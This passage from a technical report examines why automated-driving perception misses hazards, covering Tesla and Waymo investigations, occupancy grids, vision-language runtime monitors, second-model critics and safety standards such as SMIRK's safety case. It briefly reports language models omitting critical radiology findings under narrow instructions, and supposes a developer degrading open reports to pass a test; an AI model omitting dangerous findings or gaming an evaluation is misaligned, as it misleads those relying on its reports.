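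A narrow task scope can't explain these failures, because the vehicle ahead is among the first things any driving system must find, and it was the only object that even Shin's strict instruction left in the task. Tesla's cameras gave the system too little usable information about that vehicle. Removing the radar limited what the system could sense but didn't change its task.

The late warnings matter because the supervising driver is the safeguard in such a system. At 60 mph, a car covers 54 to 80 metres in the two to three seconds a surprised driver needs to react at night. A driver watching the road may notice the fog without an alert, but may not know that it has become too thick for the cameras.

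Tesla began work on an update to the warning software on 28 June 2024, one day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. Tesla has also said publicly that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the problem of glare. In March 2026, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had introduced the technique or which cars had it.

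The nine crashes may be an undercount. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its internal data and labelling had prevented it from identifying crashes consistently, which the agency believes could have led to under-reporting. In July 2026, NHTSA demanded the miles driven each month in each driving mode, which would provide a denominator for a crash rate (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*). It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system.

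### Where each hazard was lost

The table assigns each case to the nearest of the four ways of losing a hazard.

| Case | What happened | Nearest category |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix ramps | Cars did not recognise closure signs | Missed detection or misclassification |
| Waymo, Bay Area freeway lanes | Cars drove between cones into work zones | Missed detection, misclassification or wrong priority |
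| Waymo, school buses before the update | Cars yielded, then moved off to avoid impeding a priority vehicle | Wrong priority |
| Waymo, Austin school bus, 12 January 2026 | Car stopped and asked for help; a remote agent gave the wrong answer | None; human error |
| Waymo, other school buses after the update | Cars passed stopped buses | Unknown |
| Waymo, flooded road | Car detected water, slowed and drove on | Probably wrong priority |
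| Waymo, child in Santa Monica | Child ran out from behind a parked SUV | None established |
| Waymo, roadway barriers | Cars hit stationary barriers | Unknown |
| Tesla, reduced visibility | System lost or never detected vehicles ahead; warnings came late or not at all | Missed detection, from degraded sensing |

No case clearly shows a system detecting a hazard and failing to report it. The Tesla warnings come closest because the software may sometimes have detected poor visibility and alerted the driver too late, but NHTSA does not separate those crashes from crashes in which the software detected nothing. Such failures may also be present but unrecognisable, since a company could accurately report that a car "did not recognize" a closure sign even if a detector had identified the sign and a later filter had deleted it.

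In its July letter to Tesla, NHTSA asked for the greatest distances at which the system detects an object and at which it classifies one, in clear conditions and in fog, smoke and glare. Waymo's recall report contains no such figures for a ramp-closure sign. Asking for them would help engineers outside the company judge whether the cars in Phoenix probably missed the signs altogether or detected them without identifying them.

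## Tests of remedies

Vision models miss hazards in different ways, and each needs a different remedy, so researchers have tested several kinds. Some mark space as occupied without identifying the object, which helps with objects that a detector never registers. Others replace class names with attributes, add a monitor that detects unusual scenes, or give a second model an open-ended instruction. Apart from some drone flights, the published tests used recorded, simulated or generated scenes, or written descriptions. They show how often a remedy recognises a hazard, but not how much it would reduce a car's crash rate.

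### Marking space as filled

An *occupancy grid* divides the space around the car into cells and estimates the probability that something fills each one. In the classical version, a lidar beam raises that probability for the cell where it ends and lowers it for the cells it crosses on the way. The calculation uses odds, the probability that a cell is filled divided by the probability that it is empty:

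new odds = old odds × P(reading if filled) / P(reading if empty)

Suppose a beam is 2.5 times as likely to end in a cell if the cell is filled than if it is empty. After three beams end there, a cell that started at even odds has odds of 2.5³ ≈ 15.6 to 1 of being filled, a probability of 94%. The calculation doesn't use the object's class, so an upright mattress gets the same result as a car. Lidar clustering doesn't use classes either, which is why it boxed more of CODA's large unfamiliar objects than the camera detectors did.

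Because one classical lidar algorithm uses simple geometry, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) were able to derive strict limits on what it can detect, in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection*. Developers can use those limits to work out what kind of lidar a given safety standard requires, which nobody had managed to do for neural networks. The researchers also argue that the faults behind fatal crashes of automated vehicles started with a failure to detect that an obstacle existed. The Tempe crash doesn't fit that description, because Uber's system had registered the woman in time to stop.

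A ladder lying flat remains difficult to detect. A grid 80 metres long, 80 wide and 6.4 high, with cells 40 centimetres across, has 640,000 cells. A ladder 8 centimetres thick fills a fifth of a cell's height, and the same cell may contain the road surface. Cells of 10 centimetres would separate the two better, but the grid would then have 41 million of them. Even then, a ground filter could remove the ladder from the data before it reached the grid.

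Finer grid cells would not help a car interpret signs. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes lidar as supplying the three-dimensional shape of the scene and cameras as reading street signs. A "ramp closed" board fills the same cells as an advertisement of the same size. A grid can keep the car from hitting the board, but it marks the ramp behind the board as passable because the ramp is empty. The gaps between the cones that Waymo's cars drove through in the Bay Area were also empty.

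Newer systems use a neural network to predict which cells are filled, sometimes from cameras alone. The survey *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) defines their task as deciding whether each cell is occupied by a specific category of object. The cells preserve an object's shape better than a box does, but assigning them categories makes the system depend on a label set again.

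In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a network can flag the cells of unfamiliar objects. Their method had an AuROC of 65.5%, meaning it would rank a random unfamiliar cell as stranger than a random familiar one about two times in three, compared with half the time for guessing. As with the lidar anomaly scores, a failure to flag an object as unfamiliar doesn't mean the car would hit it.

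A grid that detects objects without classifying them also marks cells as occupied when the objects are harmless. A plastic bag looks much the same as a toolbox in the grid, and a cloud of exhaust can look like a solid object. The planner needs more information than whether a cell is occupied to brake only when necessary.

### Attributes in place of classes

A vision model doesn't necessarily need to name a hazard. In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to estimate, for every pixel of a camera image, how suitable the place is to drive on and how bad it would be to hit what is there.

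The first answer, drivability, has seven ranks. The car's own lane ranks highest, followed by lanes it may legally change into. The oncoming lane is near the bottom, and rank 0 covers everything the car must not enter. The second answer, vulnerability, runs from 0 (nothing to hit) through light obstacles, walls and vehicles to 4 (people, cyclists and animals). The categories are still fixed, but every object fits into them. For example, a mattress fits none of the 19 Cityscapes classes but can be labelled as a light obstacle where the car must not drive.

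The model runs Qwen3.5, a vision-language model, once per image without generating text. It takes the activations from layer 19 of 32, where each set describes a patch of 32 by 32 pixels. A small decoder combines these with detail from the original image to produce two sharp maps. Zhang, Gao and colleagues trained it on 3,752 frames from the CARLA driving simulator, which provides the direction of every lane and the class of every object.

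The researchers then tested VOLA on objects missing from the training data, using real photographs from the *SegmentMeIfYouCan* anomaly track and simulated images from StreetHazards. For each set, the table gives the share of those objects' pixels that received the right vulnerability rank from VOLA and from the best of four camera-only networks trained on the same attributes.

| Vulnerability rank | VOLA, real | SegFormer, real | VOLA, simulated | UperNet, simulated |
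|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: light obstacles | 38.3% | 17.7% | 78.9% | 64.6% |
| 2: walls, heavy structures | – | – | 79.2% | 86.9% |
| 3: vehicles | 92.3% | 83.8% | 55.9% | 44.3% |
| 4: people, cyclists, animals | 77.5% | 69.6% | 54.9% | 39.2% |
| Mean | 69.4% | 57.1% | 67.2% | 58.7% |

Six other vision-language systems received the rank descriptions as prompts but were not trained on them. The best, LISA, averaged 53.9% on the real photographs. It also marked about 30% of the unfamiliar objects' pixels as drivable, so prompting alone is a poor substitute for training on this task.

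In the simulated set, the gain is largest for people, cyclists and animals. In the real photographs, it is largest for light obstacles, the rank that would include most road debris, but VOLA still gets more than 60% of those pixels wrong. How much these errors matter depends on whether VOLA overestimates or underestimates the hazard. A car would brake too hard for a cardboard box ranked as a person, and would have no reason to brake for one ranked as "nothing to hit".

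Drivability offers some protection against the second error. VOLA marked 98.6% of the unfamiliar pixels in the real photographs as places not to drive, and the camera-only networks did about equally well. The vision-language model therefore adds little to the decision to avoid an object. It helps instead with judging how much harm a collision would do. The experiment can't show that attributes work better than classes, because every trained network learned attributes. A class-based network that mistook a mattress for a car would also have led the planner to avoid it.

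Attributes are a remedy for misclassification, and in principle they could also cover signs. VOLA has a drivability rank for a lane blocked by a red light, but none for a lane closed by roadworks. Using VOLA would require running a vision-language model on every image. Nobody has yet connected it to a planner, so its effect on driving is unknown.

### Monitors for scenes that are odd in meaning

A *runtime monitor* is a separate component that checks for situations during driving in which the main system cannot be trusted. Anomaly segmentation can serve as a monitor for unfamiliar objects. Since 2023, researchers have also built monitors for familiar objects in misleading places, such as a stop sign printed on a billboard.

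Elhafsi, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Anomaly Detection with Large Language Models*, tested a monitor that combined an object detector with a language model. Twice a second, the detector turned simulated camera images into written lists of objects, and the language model judged whether anything on the list could cause unsafe behaviour. The monitor caught 92% of 50 anomalies and raised false alarms on 22% of 1,585 ordinary observations. The 92% is generous because a single alarm at any time while the anomaly was in view counted as a success. With perfect lists, the monitor caught every anomaly and false alarms fell to 8%, so most of the errors came from the object detector.

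The same monitor missed most of the mistakes made by the car's own detector. It raised a warning in 9% of the cases where the detector had made an error and in 42% of those where it had made none. SCOD, a conventional method that measures a detector's uncertainty, caught 80% of the errors with a similar rate of false alarms. A language model that checks only whether the detector's list is plausible will miss errors that leave the list plausible.

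Speed was the next problem. Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models*, split the monitor into a fast check and a slow one. The fast check turns the current scene into a vector *e*, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares it with vectors *eᵢ* from earlier, uneventful trips. In the simplest version, the anomaly score is

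s(e) = −max over i of (e · eᵢ) / (‖e‖ ‖eᵢ‖)

which is high when nothing in the car's experience resembles the scene. The researchers set the alarm threshold so that 5% of ordinary scenes exceed it. An alarm doesn't stop the vehicle. It starts the slow check, in which a large language model reasons about whether the oddity is dangerous. Meanwhile the planner follows a path from which it can still either continue or reach a safe stopping place.

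The smallest model took 0.03 seconds to compute a vector on a computer suitable for a robot, while GPT-4, accessed over the internet, took almost 19 seconds to reason. In 500 simulated drone flights, the planner that allowed for a delay of up to 1.5 seconds always reached the refuge chosen by the language model, while one that ignored the delay reached it in 23%.

The fast check depends heavily on which ordinary trips it has stored for comparison. A version that worked directly on images caught 86% of anomalies in simulated driving, with a false alarm rate of 5%. When the researchers removed the test routes from the stored trips, the false alarm rate rose to 57%, because the check flagged unfamiliar streets as well as unfamiliar dangers. A robotaxi company that moved into a new city could have the same problem.

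### The monitors of 2025 and 2026

Later monitors give the image directly to a vision-language model, without running an object detector first. Brusnicki, Pop and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Unlock Semantic Anomaly Detection?*, asked 32 models whether real traffic scenes were anomalous. GPT-5 caught 77% of the anomalies but took 29 seconds per image. Claude Opus 4.1 caught 38%. Models did much better when first asked to describe the street, the signs and signals, the moving objects and the weather. This raised the recall of Gemini 2.0 Flash from 62% to 90%, but required five queries per image.

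The researchers used these descriptions to label thousands of images, corrected many of the labels by hand and trained a small open model on them. It caught 90.8% of anomalies in 0.08 seconds, with a precision of 97%. Half of the test images were anomalous, though, so precision would be far lower on a road. The reported accuracy implies false alarms on about 3.2% of ordinary images. If one image in a thousand were anomalous, a thousand images would yield about 0.9 correct alarms and 32 false ones, and precision would fall to about 3%.

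In *A Semantic Observer Layer for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), Runwal, Gajare and colleagues tested a monitor meant to hand control to a fail-safe system. It examined five-second stretches of video from practice clips for the British hazard perception test and took about half a second to process each one. It caught 51 of 66 hazards but raised false alarms in 84 of 180 normal stretches. Storing the model's weights in a 4-bit format saved only a twentieth of a second and cut the share of hazards caught from 77% to 11%.

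Runwal and colleagues aimed for at least 80% precision, to limit needless fail-safe stops, and report that the system achieved it. That result comes from still images of road damage, 79% of which were positive. On video, precision was 38%.

*Action-Conditioned VLM Monitoring for Autonomous Vehicle Semantic Anomalies* (Adejumo, Ankalkope and colleagues, 2026) tests a monitor that checks whether the car's action suits the scene, whereas the monitors above assess only the scene. This makes it the closest test of a remedy for wrong priority. A vision-language model takes a short video clip, selects whether the car should continue, slow, stop or wait, and compares that with what the car did. If it selected a stop and the car only slowed, as Waymo's car did at the flooded road, it raises an alarm.

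On 235 computer-generated clips, this monitor caught 77% of the wrong actions and raised false alarms on 15 of 125 correct ones (12%). Asking a single question about the whole video caught 54%, with 7% false alarms. In a second run with slightly different timing, the monitor caught 65 of the 70 wrong actions in which the car reacted to a harmless object, but only 19 of the 40 in which the car ignored a real hazard.

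The median delay in that run was 46.9 seconds on a data-centre chip. A car at 40 mph covers more than 800 metres in that time. The monitor also needs to observe the action first, so an alarm about floodwater would come after the car had driven into it. The monitor is currently better suited to sorting recorded drives than to intervening while a car is driving.

### Waymo's fast and slow components

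Waymo has put a vision-language model inside its driving system, as *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes. A sensor fusion encoder combines camera, lidar and radar data over time and identifies objects and their properties so the car can react quickly. Alongside it, a "driving VLM", trained using Google's Gemini, interprets camera images of rare and complicated scenes. Both feed a third component, which predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's path.

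The company gives the example of a burning vehicle ahead. The lane beside it may be physically clear, so an occupancy grid would show it as passable. The vision-language model, however, can signal that the car should turn around or take another route. The same mechanism could in principle handle a closure sign.

Waymo uses the fast component because it considers vision-language models too slow for real-time control and too weak at judging space. In Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov gives the example of an object appearing from behind a parked car, where "milliseconds really matter". Waymo trains smaller models to reproduce the behaviour of the large ones so that they can run on the car's computer. A separate validation layer checks every proposed path against physical limits and traffic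 law.

The design addresses several ways a system can miss a hazard, but neither of Waymo's posts reports how often the slow component recognises a rare scene or gives a false alarm. The freeway work-zone and flood events of April and May 2026 happened after Waymo had published the design, so having both components does not guarantee that such events are prevented. The recall reports do not show what either component output during those events.

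A Waymo slide lists text prompts among the inputs to the company's driving VLM. If Waymo uses such prompts on the road, a narrowly worded one could cause the kind of omission that Shin measured.

### A second model with an open instruction

Shin also tested a direct remedy for such omissions. GPT-4o mini received 24 radiology descriptions with an instruction to report on the lung nodule, and it left out the dangerous finding every time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then received each description and GPT-4o mini's report, with an instruction to flag any critical finding the report had omitted, and it flagged all 24 missing findings.

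A model that objected to every description would have scored just as well, so Shin added 24 descriptions with no dangerous finding besides the nodule. The second model raised false alerts on three of them, a rate of 0.12. The rate rises to 0.17 if it includes alerts that only one of the two judges recognised as false. In one of the three alerts, the model disputed the nodule's category and follow-up, and in the other two it objected that the report had left out reassuring details. It did not invent an urgent finding in any of them.

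Both rates are uncertain because there are so few cases. At 95% confidence, a critic with a perfect score on 24 cases could still miss up to about 12% of findings, and one with three false alerts in 24 could have a true false-alert rate from 3% to 32%. The 24 texts also contain only six different dangerous findings.

In radiology the cost is modest: one more query per report and an occasional unnecessary check by a doctor. A car produces new images continuously. As an illustration, suppose that a second model examined the road once a second and kept the same false-alert rate:

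3,600 queries an hour × 0.12 = 432 false alerts an hour

Nobody has measured this on a road, and the true figure could be much lower or higher. The table applies the same arithmetic to the monitors described above. Their tests used different material and different ways of counting successes, so the table shows only the scale of the problem.

| Test | Material | Hazards caught | False-alert rate | False alerts an hour, at one query a second |
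|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elhafsi and colleagues | Simulated driving | 92% | 0.22 | 792 |
| Brusnicki and colleagues, trained model | Road photographs | 91% | 0.032 | 115 |
| Runwal and colleagues | Hazard perception clips | 77% | 0.47 | 1,680 |
| Adejumo and colleagues | Generated video | 77% | 0.12 | 432 |
| Shin, second model | Radiology texts | 100% | 0.12 | 432 |

To limit needless reactions to one in 100 hours of driving, a company would need a false-alert rate of one in 360,000 queries, about 43,000 times lower than 0.12. Runwal and colleagues propose a common filter for their monitor, which is to act only after several alerts in a row. If false alerts were independent, three in a row would occur with probability 0.12³ ≈ 0.0017, or about six times an hour, and five in a row about once in 11 hours.

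The filter waits for a fifth alert, which comes four seconds after the first. At 40 mph, the car covers about 70 metres in that time. The filter also removes fewer false alerts than calculated, because it only removes brief errors. A billboard that triggers one false alert will probably trigger the next four, since it is still in view.

### Blind spots that two models share

A second model is most useful if it fails on different scenes from the first. Suppose each misses a tenth of hazards. If their misses are independent, both miss the same hazard in 1% of cases. With a correlation ρ between the misses, the share that both miss is

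P(both miss) = m₁m₂ + ρ √[m₁(1 − m₁) m₂(1 − m₂)]

For m₁ = m₂ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.5, this gives a joint miss rate of 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 5.5%. The second model then removes 45% of the first model's misses, compared with 90% if their misses were independent.

*Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help* (2021) examined the errors of several neural networks that performed the same vision task. It found that developers can't assume these errors are independent, even when the networks use different sources of data. The result does not directly apply to sensors that work on different physical principles, such as cameras and lidar, which is a reason to back up a camera with lidar rather than with a second network on the same images.

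Shin's test could not show whether two models would both miss a hazard absent from their shared input, because both read the same description and the dangerous finding was written in it. If glare blinds a camera, as in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, a second model given the same image will also miss the vehicle ahead, even if its instruction is open-ended.

Two models may also make the same mistake. In *Vision Foundation Model Embedding-Based Semantic Anomaly Detection* (2025), GPT-4o classed a stop sign on a billboard as normal and described it as an important safety reminder. It flagged a truck carrying a traffic light, but the reason it gave was that the truck was out of line. In another image, it did not mention the traffic light. GPT-4o detected two of the three objects but did not identify them as things that could confuse an automated car, so asking it to report everything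 unusual would not reliably have produced the right warning.

### The harm of needless braking

False alerts matter because stopping isn't always safe. Elhafsi and colleagues first ran their simulated car without acting on the monitor, and the misleading signs and traffic lights made it stop in the middle of intersections and on freeways. If every alert triggered an emergency stop, false alerts would cause the same danger the monitor was built to prevent. In dense traffic, the driver behind may not have time to react.

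Frequent false alarms are also dangerous because engineers may weaken the system's response to them, as Uber did when it delayed emergency braking. Safety staff who receive hundreds of alerts an hour would probably start to ignore them.

More false alerts are acceptable if the car's first reaction is mild. Sinha and colleagues' planner keeps a safe stop possible while the slow check runs, and Waymo's work-zone update slows the car when it may be in a work zone. Slowing briefly does little harm if an alert about a closed lane is false. But it helps little with a ladder 30 metres ahead at 60 mph, because the car reaches the ladder in just over a second and must brake or steer on the first detection to avoid hitting it.

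## What safety standards and safety cases require of a narrow component

Safety standards and regulators partly determine whether a carmaker adds an occupancy grid, a monitor or a second model. Most of their requirements apply to the whole vehicle, but engineers build and test it in parts, so a car can run over a ladder even though every component has passed its own tests.

### From the vehicle's hazards to a component's tests

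Safety engineers first list the ways a vehicle could hurt someone, such as by hitting an object in its lane, and write a requirement to control each one. They then assign each requirement, or part of it, to particular components. Each component's team turns its assigned requirements into measurable targets and tests the component against them.

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out these steps for machine learning components. In one of their examples, an object detector must identify pedestrians on or near a crossing, in the correct position, when the car is 50 metres away. For the neural network, this becomes a requirement that each box it draws be at most 10% larger than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian. The second requirement is much easier to test, but a detector could meet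 both and still miss a person who crosses the road away from a crossing, as the woman in Tempe did.

A hazard can also be outside every component's scope. If one team is responsible for detecting people, another for vehicles, and a third for obstacles more than 15 centimetres high, no team is responsible for detecting a ladder 8 centimetres thick that is lying flat. Every component passes its tests, because the mistake is in how the engineers divided the work, which no component test covers.

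A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. AMLAS handles this problem by having the safety case for a component explicitly assume that engineers assigned the right requirements to it. Hawkins and colleagues place the evidence for that assumption in the safety case for the whole system. They also let engineers demand less of a component if another part provides backup. A detector can therefore have a good safety case even if the car is unsafe. Only the vehicle's own safety case can rule that out, and companies seldom publish it in full.

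### What the standards require for unspecified hazards

ISO 26262, the established safety standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards from systems that work as designed, under the name "safety of the intended functionality". These hazards arise when the specification is incomplete or the system performs too poorly. For example, a detector may ignore a ladder because it has no label for one. The standard sorts driving scenarios into four areas, shown here with invented examples.

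| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a lead car braking in daylight | Area 2: a flat ladder that engineers know the detector misses |
| Unknown | Area 4: an untested style of barrier that the car happens to avoid | Area 3: an untested style of ramp closure that the car drives past |

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) outlines how developers try to shrink the two unsafe areas. Engineers first test whether the system handles the unsafe scenarios they know about, then search for unknown ones. Each one they find becomes known, and they either change the system or accept the risk if it is small enough.

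Under ISO 21448, a developer can't dismiss the ladder just because it is missing from the label set. But nobody can count the scenarios in Area 3, and the standard leaves the developer to set and justify an acceptable level of remaining risk.

ISO/PAS 8800:2024 applies similar principles to AI components. Developers derive a component's safety requirements from those of the vehicle, define the inputs it will encounter, and show that the training and test data represent those inputs. They still analyze the vehicle's hazards under the other two standards. If that analysis omits fallen cargo, the AI component's requirements and data will probably omit it too.

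UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers vehicles that drive without human supervision. It requires a safety case for the whole vehicle and contains long lists of topics that the case must address. These lists can remind developers of hazards they overlooked. The standard also requires developers to keep collecting evidence after release. But it sets no minimum detection rate, so two companies could address the same topic with very different levels of performance.

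SAE J3016, the source of the widely used levels of driving automation, defines terms and sets no performance requirements, but it does establish who is responsible for noticing the ladder. It defines "object and event detection and response" as monitoring the road, recognising objects and events, and responding to them, with no fixed list of objects. An automated driving system has to do all of this within its operational design domain. At Level 2, a driver assistance system both steers and controls speed, but the driver has to supervise the system and the vehicle's surroundings, according to rules published in EUR-Lex, the EU's law database. The maker of a Level 2 system can therefore rely on the driver to notice the ladder, while in a driverless car some other component has to detect it.

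### The UN rules of 2026

Many countries may soon legally require automated driving systems to cover the whole driving task. The UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale and recognise each other's approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on 30 July. The regulation will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it is not in force in early December 2026 but could be at the end of January 2027. A second text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, has legal effect only where a country writes it into its own law. NHTSA (2026)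 sought public comment on a draft to help form the US government's position. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).

Under the global text, a manufacturer must present a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire driving task, according to a summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). It must also test the system in simulation, on tracks and on roads, and monitor it after release. The draft's central principle, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*, is that the system must perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver". This is a higher standard than matching the average human crash rate. A careful driver would avoid a ladder and obey a closure sign,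 so a manufacturer would struggle to excuse a system that missed either because its label set didn't include them.

According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN drafts relied more on the safety case, the company's safety management, and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. The US braking rule relies more on such tests, which gives carmakers a reason to design mainly for the hazards tested. The UN approach avoids that incentive, but it depends on an assessor noticing any hazard the manufacturer overlooked.

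Regulators are still working on the rules. GlobalAutoRegs lists papers from an October 2026 meeting at which the United Kingdom identified requirements in Regulation No. 185 that had no matching assessment provisions. Japan proposed studying whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, because outsiders can't easily trace their decisions. Such a system may have no separate detector to which engineers could assign a requirement. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, may add chapters on safety cases and work zones, and is accepting comments until July 2027.

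### SMIRK, a narrow component with a public safety case

Borg and colleagues built SMIRK, an emergency braking system that brakes for pedestrians and runs only in a driving simulator, and used the AMLAS method to argue that it is safe. They released the software, the data and the complete safety case for its pedestrian recognition, so outsiders can check how each requirement led to a test.

SMIRK must brake "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. Its operational design domain is a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. The pedestrian must be upright and either standing still or moving in a straight line at a constant speed below 15 km/h. A person sitting or lying on the road, like the woman in front of the Cruise car, is outside this domain.

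The words "only if" make braking for anything else an error. If SMIRK misclassified a deer in the road as a pedestrian and braked, it would prevent a crash but violate its requirement. Borg and colleagues justify this rule on the grounds that a driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, but can't, in their judgment, counteract needless emergency braking, which can also kill. They assume the car has other systems for large animals and other kinds of collision, but don't specify those systems.

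#### Data that match the scope

The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. For example, any image with a pedestrian must contain only one, and that pedestrian must be of a type that could appear in the operational design domain. The set must also cover distances from 10 to 100 metres.

The simulator supplied eight human figures: six adults in ordinary clothes, a boy and a male road worker. The team used a sphere, a cube, a cone, a pyramid and a cylinder as objects that SMIRK should not brake for. They trained the detector on the cylinder and three of the adults, and kept the rest for testing. Nothing in the data resembles a ladder or a deer, yet the data can meet every requirement because the requirements follow from the scope. Borg and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator severely limited the variety of non-pedestrian objects.

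#### A monitor that prevents braking

SMIRK's radar first has to detect an object that the car would hit within four seconds. A neural network then checks the camera image for a pedestrian, a monitor checks whether the image resembles the training data, and a set of rules rejects physically impossible results, such as a flying pedestrian. SMIRK brakes only if the detection passes every check.

The monitor is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. It reconstructs familiar images well and unfamiliar ones badly. The error is the average squared difference between the two versions:

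e = (1/n) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

Here xᵢ is the value of pixel i in the original, x′ᵢ is its value in the reconstruction, and n is the number of pixel values. If e is above 0.004, the monitor treats the object as unfamiliar and SMIRK doesn't brake. The monitors that Elhafsi, Brusnicki and their colleagues tested instead raise an alarm when a scene is unfamiliar. Once SMIRK's monitor has rejected an object, it keeps rejecting it, whatever later images show. The SMIRK team switched the monitor off for objects closer than 10 metres because it was unreliable at that range.

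A separate team tested the detector on images that the developers had not used:

| Measure | Limit | Detector alone | Detector with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| False detections per image, within 80 m | 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Images with a missed pedestrian, within 50 m | 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |

SMIRK cannot meet the limit on false detections without the monitor. But the monitor also raised the number of misses within 50 metres about 18 times, from 165 to 2,927 out of 92,592 images. SMIRK still passes because the limit on misses is 7%.

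Nearly all the extra misses involve one figure, a road worker. In the published breakdown, adult men account for 2,546 of the 2,762 extra misses, and the road worker was the only adult man in this set of images. Each figure walked through the same scenarios, so the worker should appear in about a third of the close-range images. That implies that SMIRK missed him in roughly 8% of them, above the 7% limit. The requirement applies only to the average over all figures, so the safety case still satisfies it. Borg and colleagues calculated separate results for children, whom they considered the most difficult group, but not for the road worker. An assessor could require every group to meet the limit separately.

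In 25 simulated encounters with pedestrians, including four with the road worker, SMIRK began braking as soon as the radar reported an imminent collision. Four runs are too few to reveal an 8% miss rate. The car avoided the pedestrian in 23 of the 25 encounters. In one of the other two, a person ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 metres per second. That run still counted as a pass because the requirement was only to start braking. SMIRK never braked for any of the geometric shapes.

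#### What the argument leaves to others

The safety case makes the driver responsible for pedestrians that SMIRK misses and assigns animals and other obstacles to unspecified systems. If the monitor classifies an object as unfamiliar, SMIRK leaves the driver in control.

Cancelling the braking for unfamiliar objects can be acceptable in a car with an attentive driver. A driverless car would need a different response, because nobody else would be there to deal with them. Extending SMIRK's scope to more roads and weather conditions would not solve that.

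### A pass mark based on the model's own open report

SMIRK's tests, like most component tests, don't measure whether the component would report hazards that nobody asked it to find. Shin proposes such a measurement as a condition for using narrow systems in safety-critical work. A system would have to report unrequested hazards at no less than a fixed fraction *f* of the rate at which it reports them under an open instruction:

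R(task) ≥ f × R(open)

Shin does not say what the fraction should be. The test is simple to run and would catch a model like GPT-4o in the radiology experiment, which completed its assigned work but left out most of the dangerous findings.

The flaw is that the standard a model must meet depends on the model itself. The table shows three invented models, each tested on 100 hazards with *f* set at 0.9.

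| Model | Open rate | Narrow rate | Narrow ÷ open | Result | Hazards missed under the narrow instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Pass | 50 |
| B | 0.98 | 0.80 | 0.82 | Fail | 20 |
| C | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.00 | Pass | 20 |

Model A reports the same 50 hazards under both instructions, so it has no reporting gap, even though it misses half the hazards. Shin calculates the gap only from hazards that a model reports openly, which leaves out the other 50. Model B misses far fewer hazards but fails. Model C could be model B after its developer has made the open reports worse, which would let it pass without making anyone safer.

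The ratio does what Shin designed it to do, which is to distinguish omission from inability. For a child in the road, however, the danger is the same in both cases. An admission test therefore also needs an absolute floor *F*:

R(task) ≥ F

Testers would calculate this rate over all the hazards they staged, including those the model misses under an open instruction. With a floor of 0.99, Shin's rule adds little as a pass mark. The open rate can't exceed 1, so any model that meets the floor also reports at least 99% as many hazards as it does under an open instruction. The ratio would still be useful for diagnosis, because a model with a low ratio may need a broader instruction, while one with a low open rate needs better detection.

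The right minimum detection rate for a whole vehicle depends on how often it meets the hazard and how many dangerous misses its maker will accept. Suppose a car meets debris in its lane once in 10,000 miles, and the maker accepts one dangerous miss in 100 million miles. The car may then miss only one piece of debris in 10,000, so it must detect 99.99%. Showing this with 95% confidence would require the car to detect about 30,000 staged hazards without a miss.

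A floor should also apply to each kind of hazard separately, or a good average could hide poor results for a group like SMIRK's road worker. The component has to report a hazard while the car still has room to stop, and it must keep false reports below a limit.

Even then, a floor covers only the hazards on the testers' list, and developers will train their models on any list they know. Testers can reduce this problem by keeping some hazards secret and replacing them regularly, much as Chan and colleagues kept their benchmark's correct answers private.

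### Whether narrow components can cover every hazard together

A systems engineer could reply that no single component needs to meet such a floor, because narrow components are safe if together they cover every hazard. They are also easier to specify, test and repair than one component that does everything. A pedestrian detector doesn't have to recognise a deer if another detector does. This is the reasoning behind AMLAS's allowance for backup and SMIRK's reliance on other systems.

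The reply is sound in principle, but, as with a second model on the same images, it depends on how much the components' misses overlap. Suppose two components look for the same hazards, each misses 1%, and the car responds if either one detects something. If their misses are independent, the share that both miss is

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 = 0.01%

which just meets the 99.99% floor in the debris example. If the second component instead misses a tenth of the hazards that the first one misses, the share is

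0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 = 0.1%

or ten times as many. A correlation of only about 0.09 between the misses is enough to cause this.

Hazards outside both scopes matter even more. If they make up 1% of all hazards, and the components' misses on the rest are independent, the car misses

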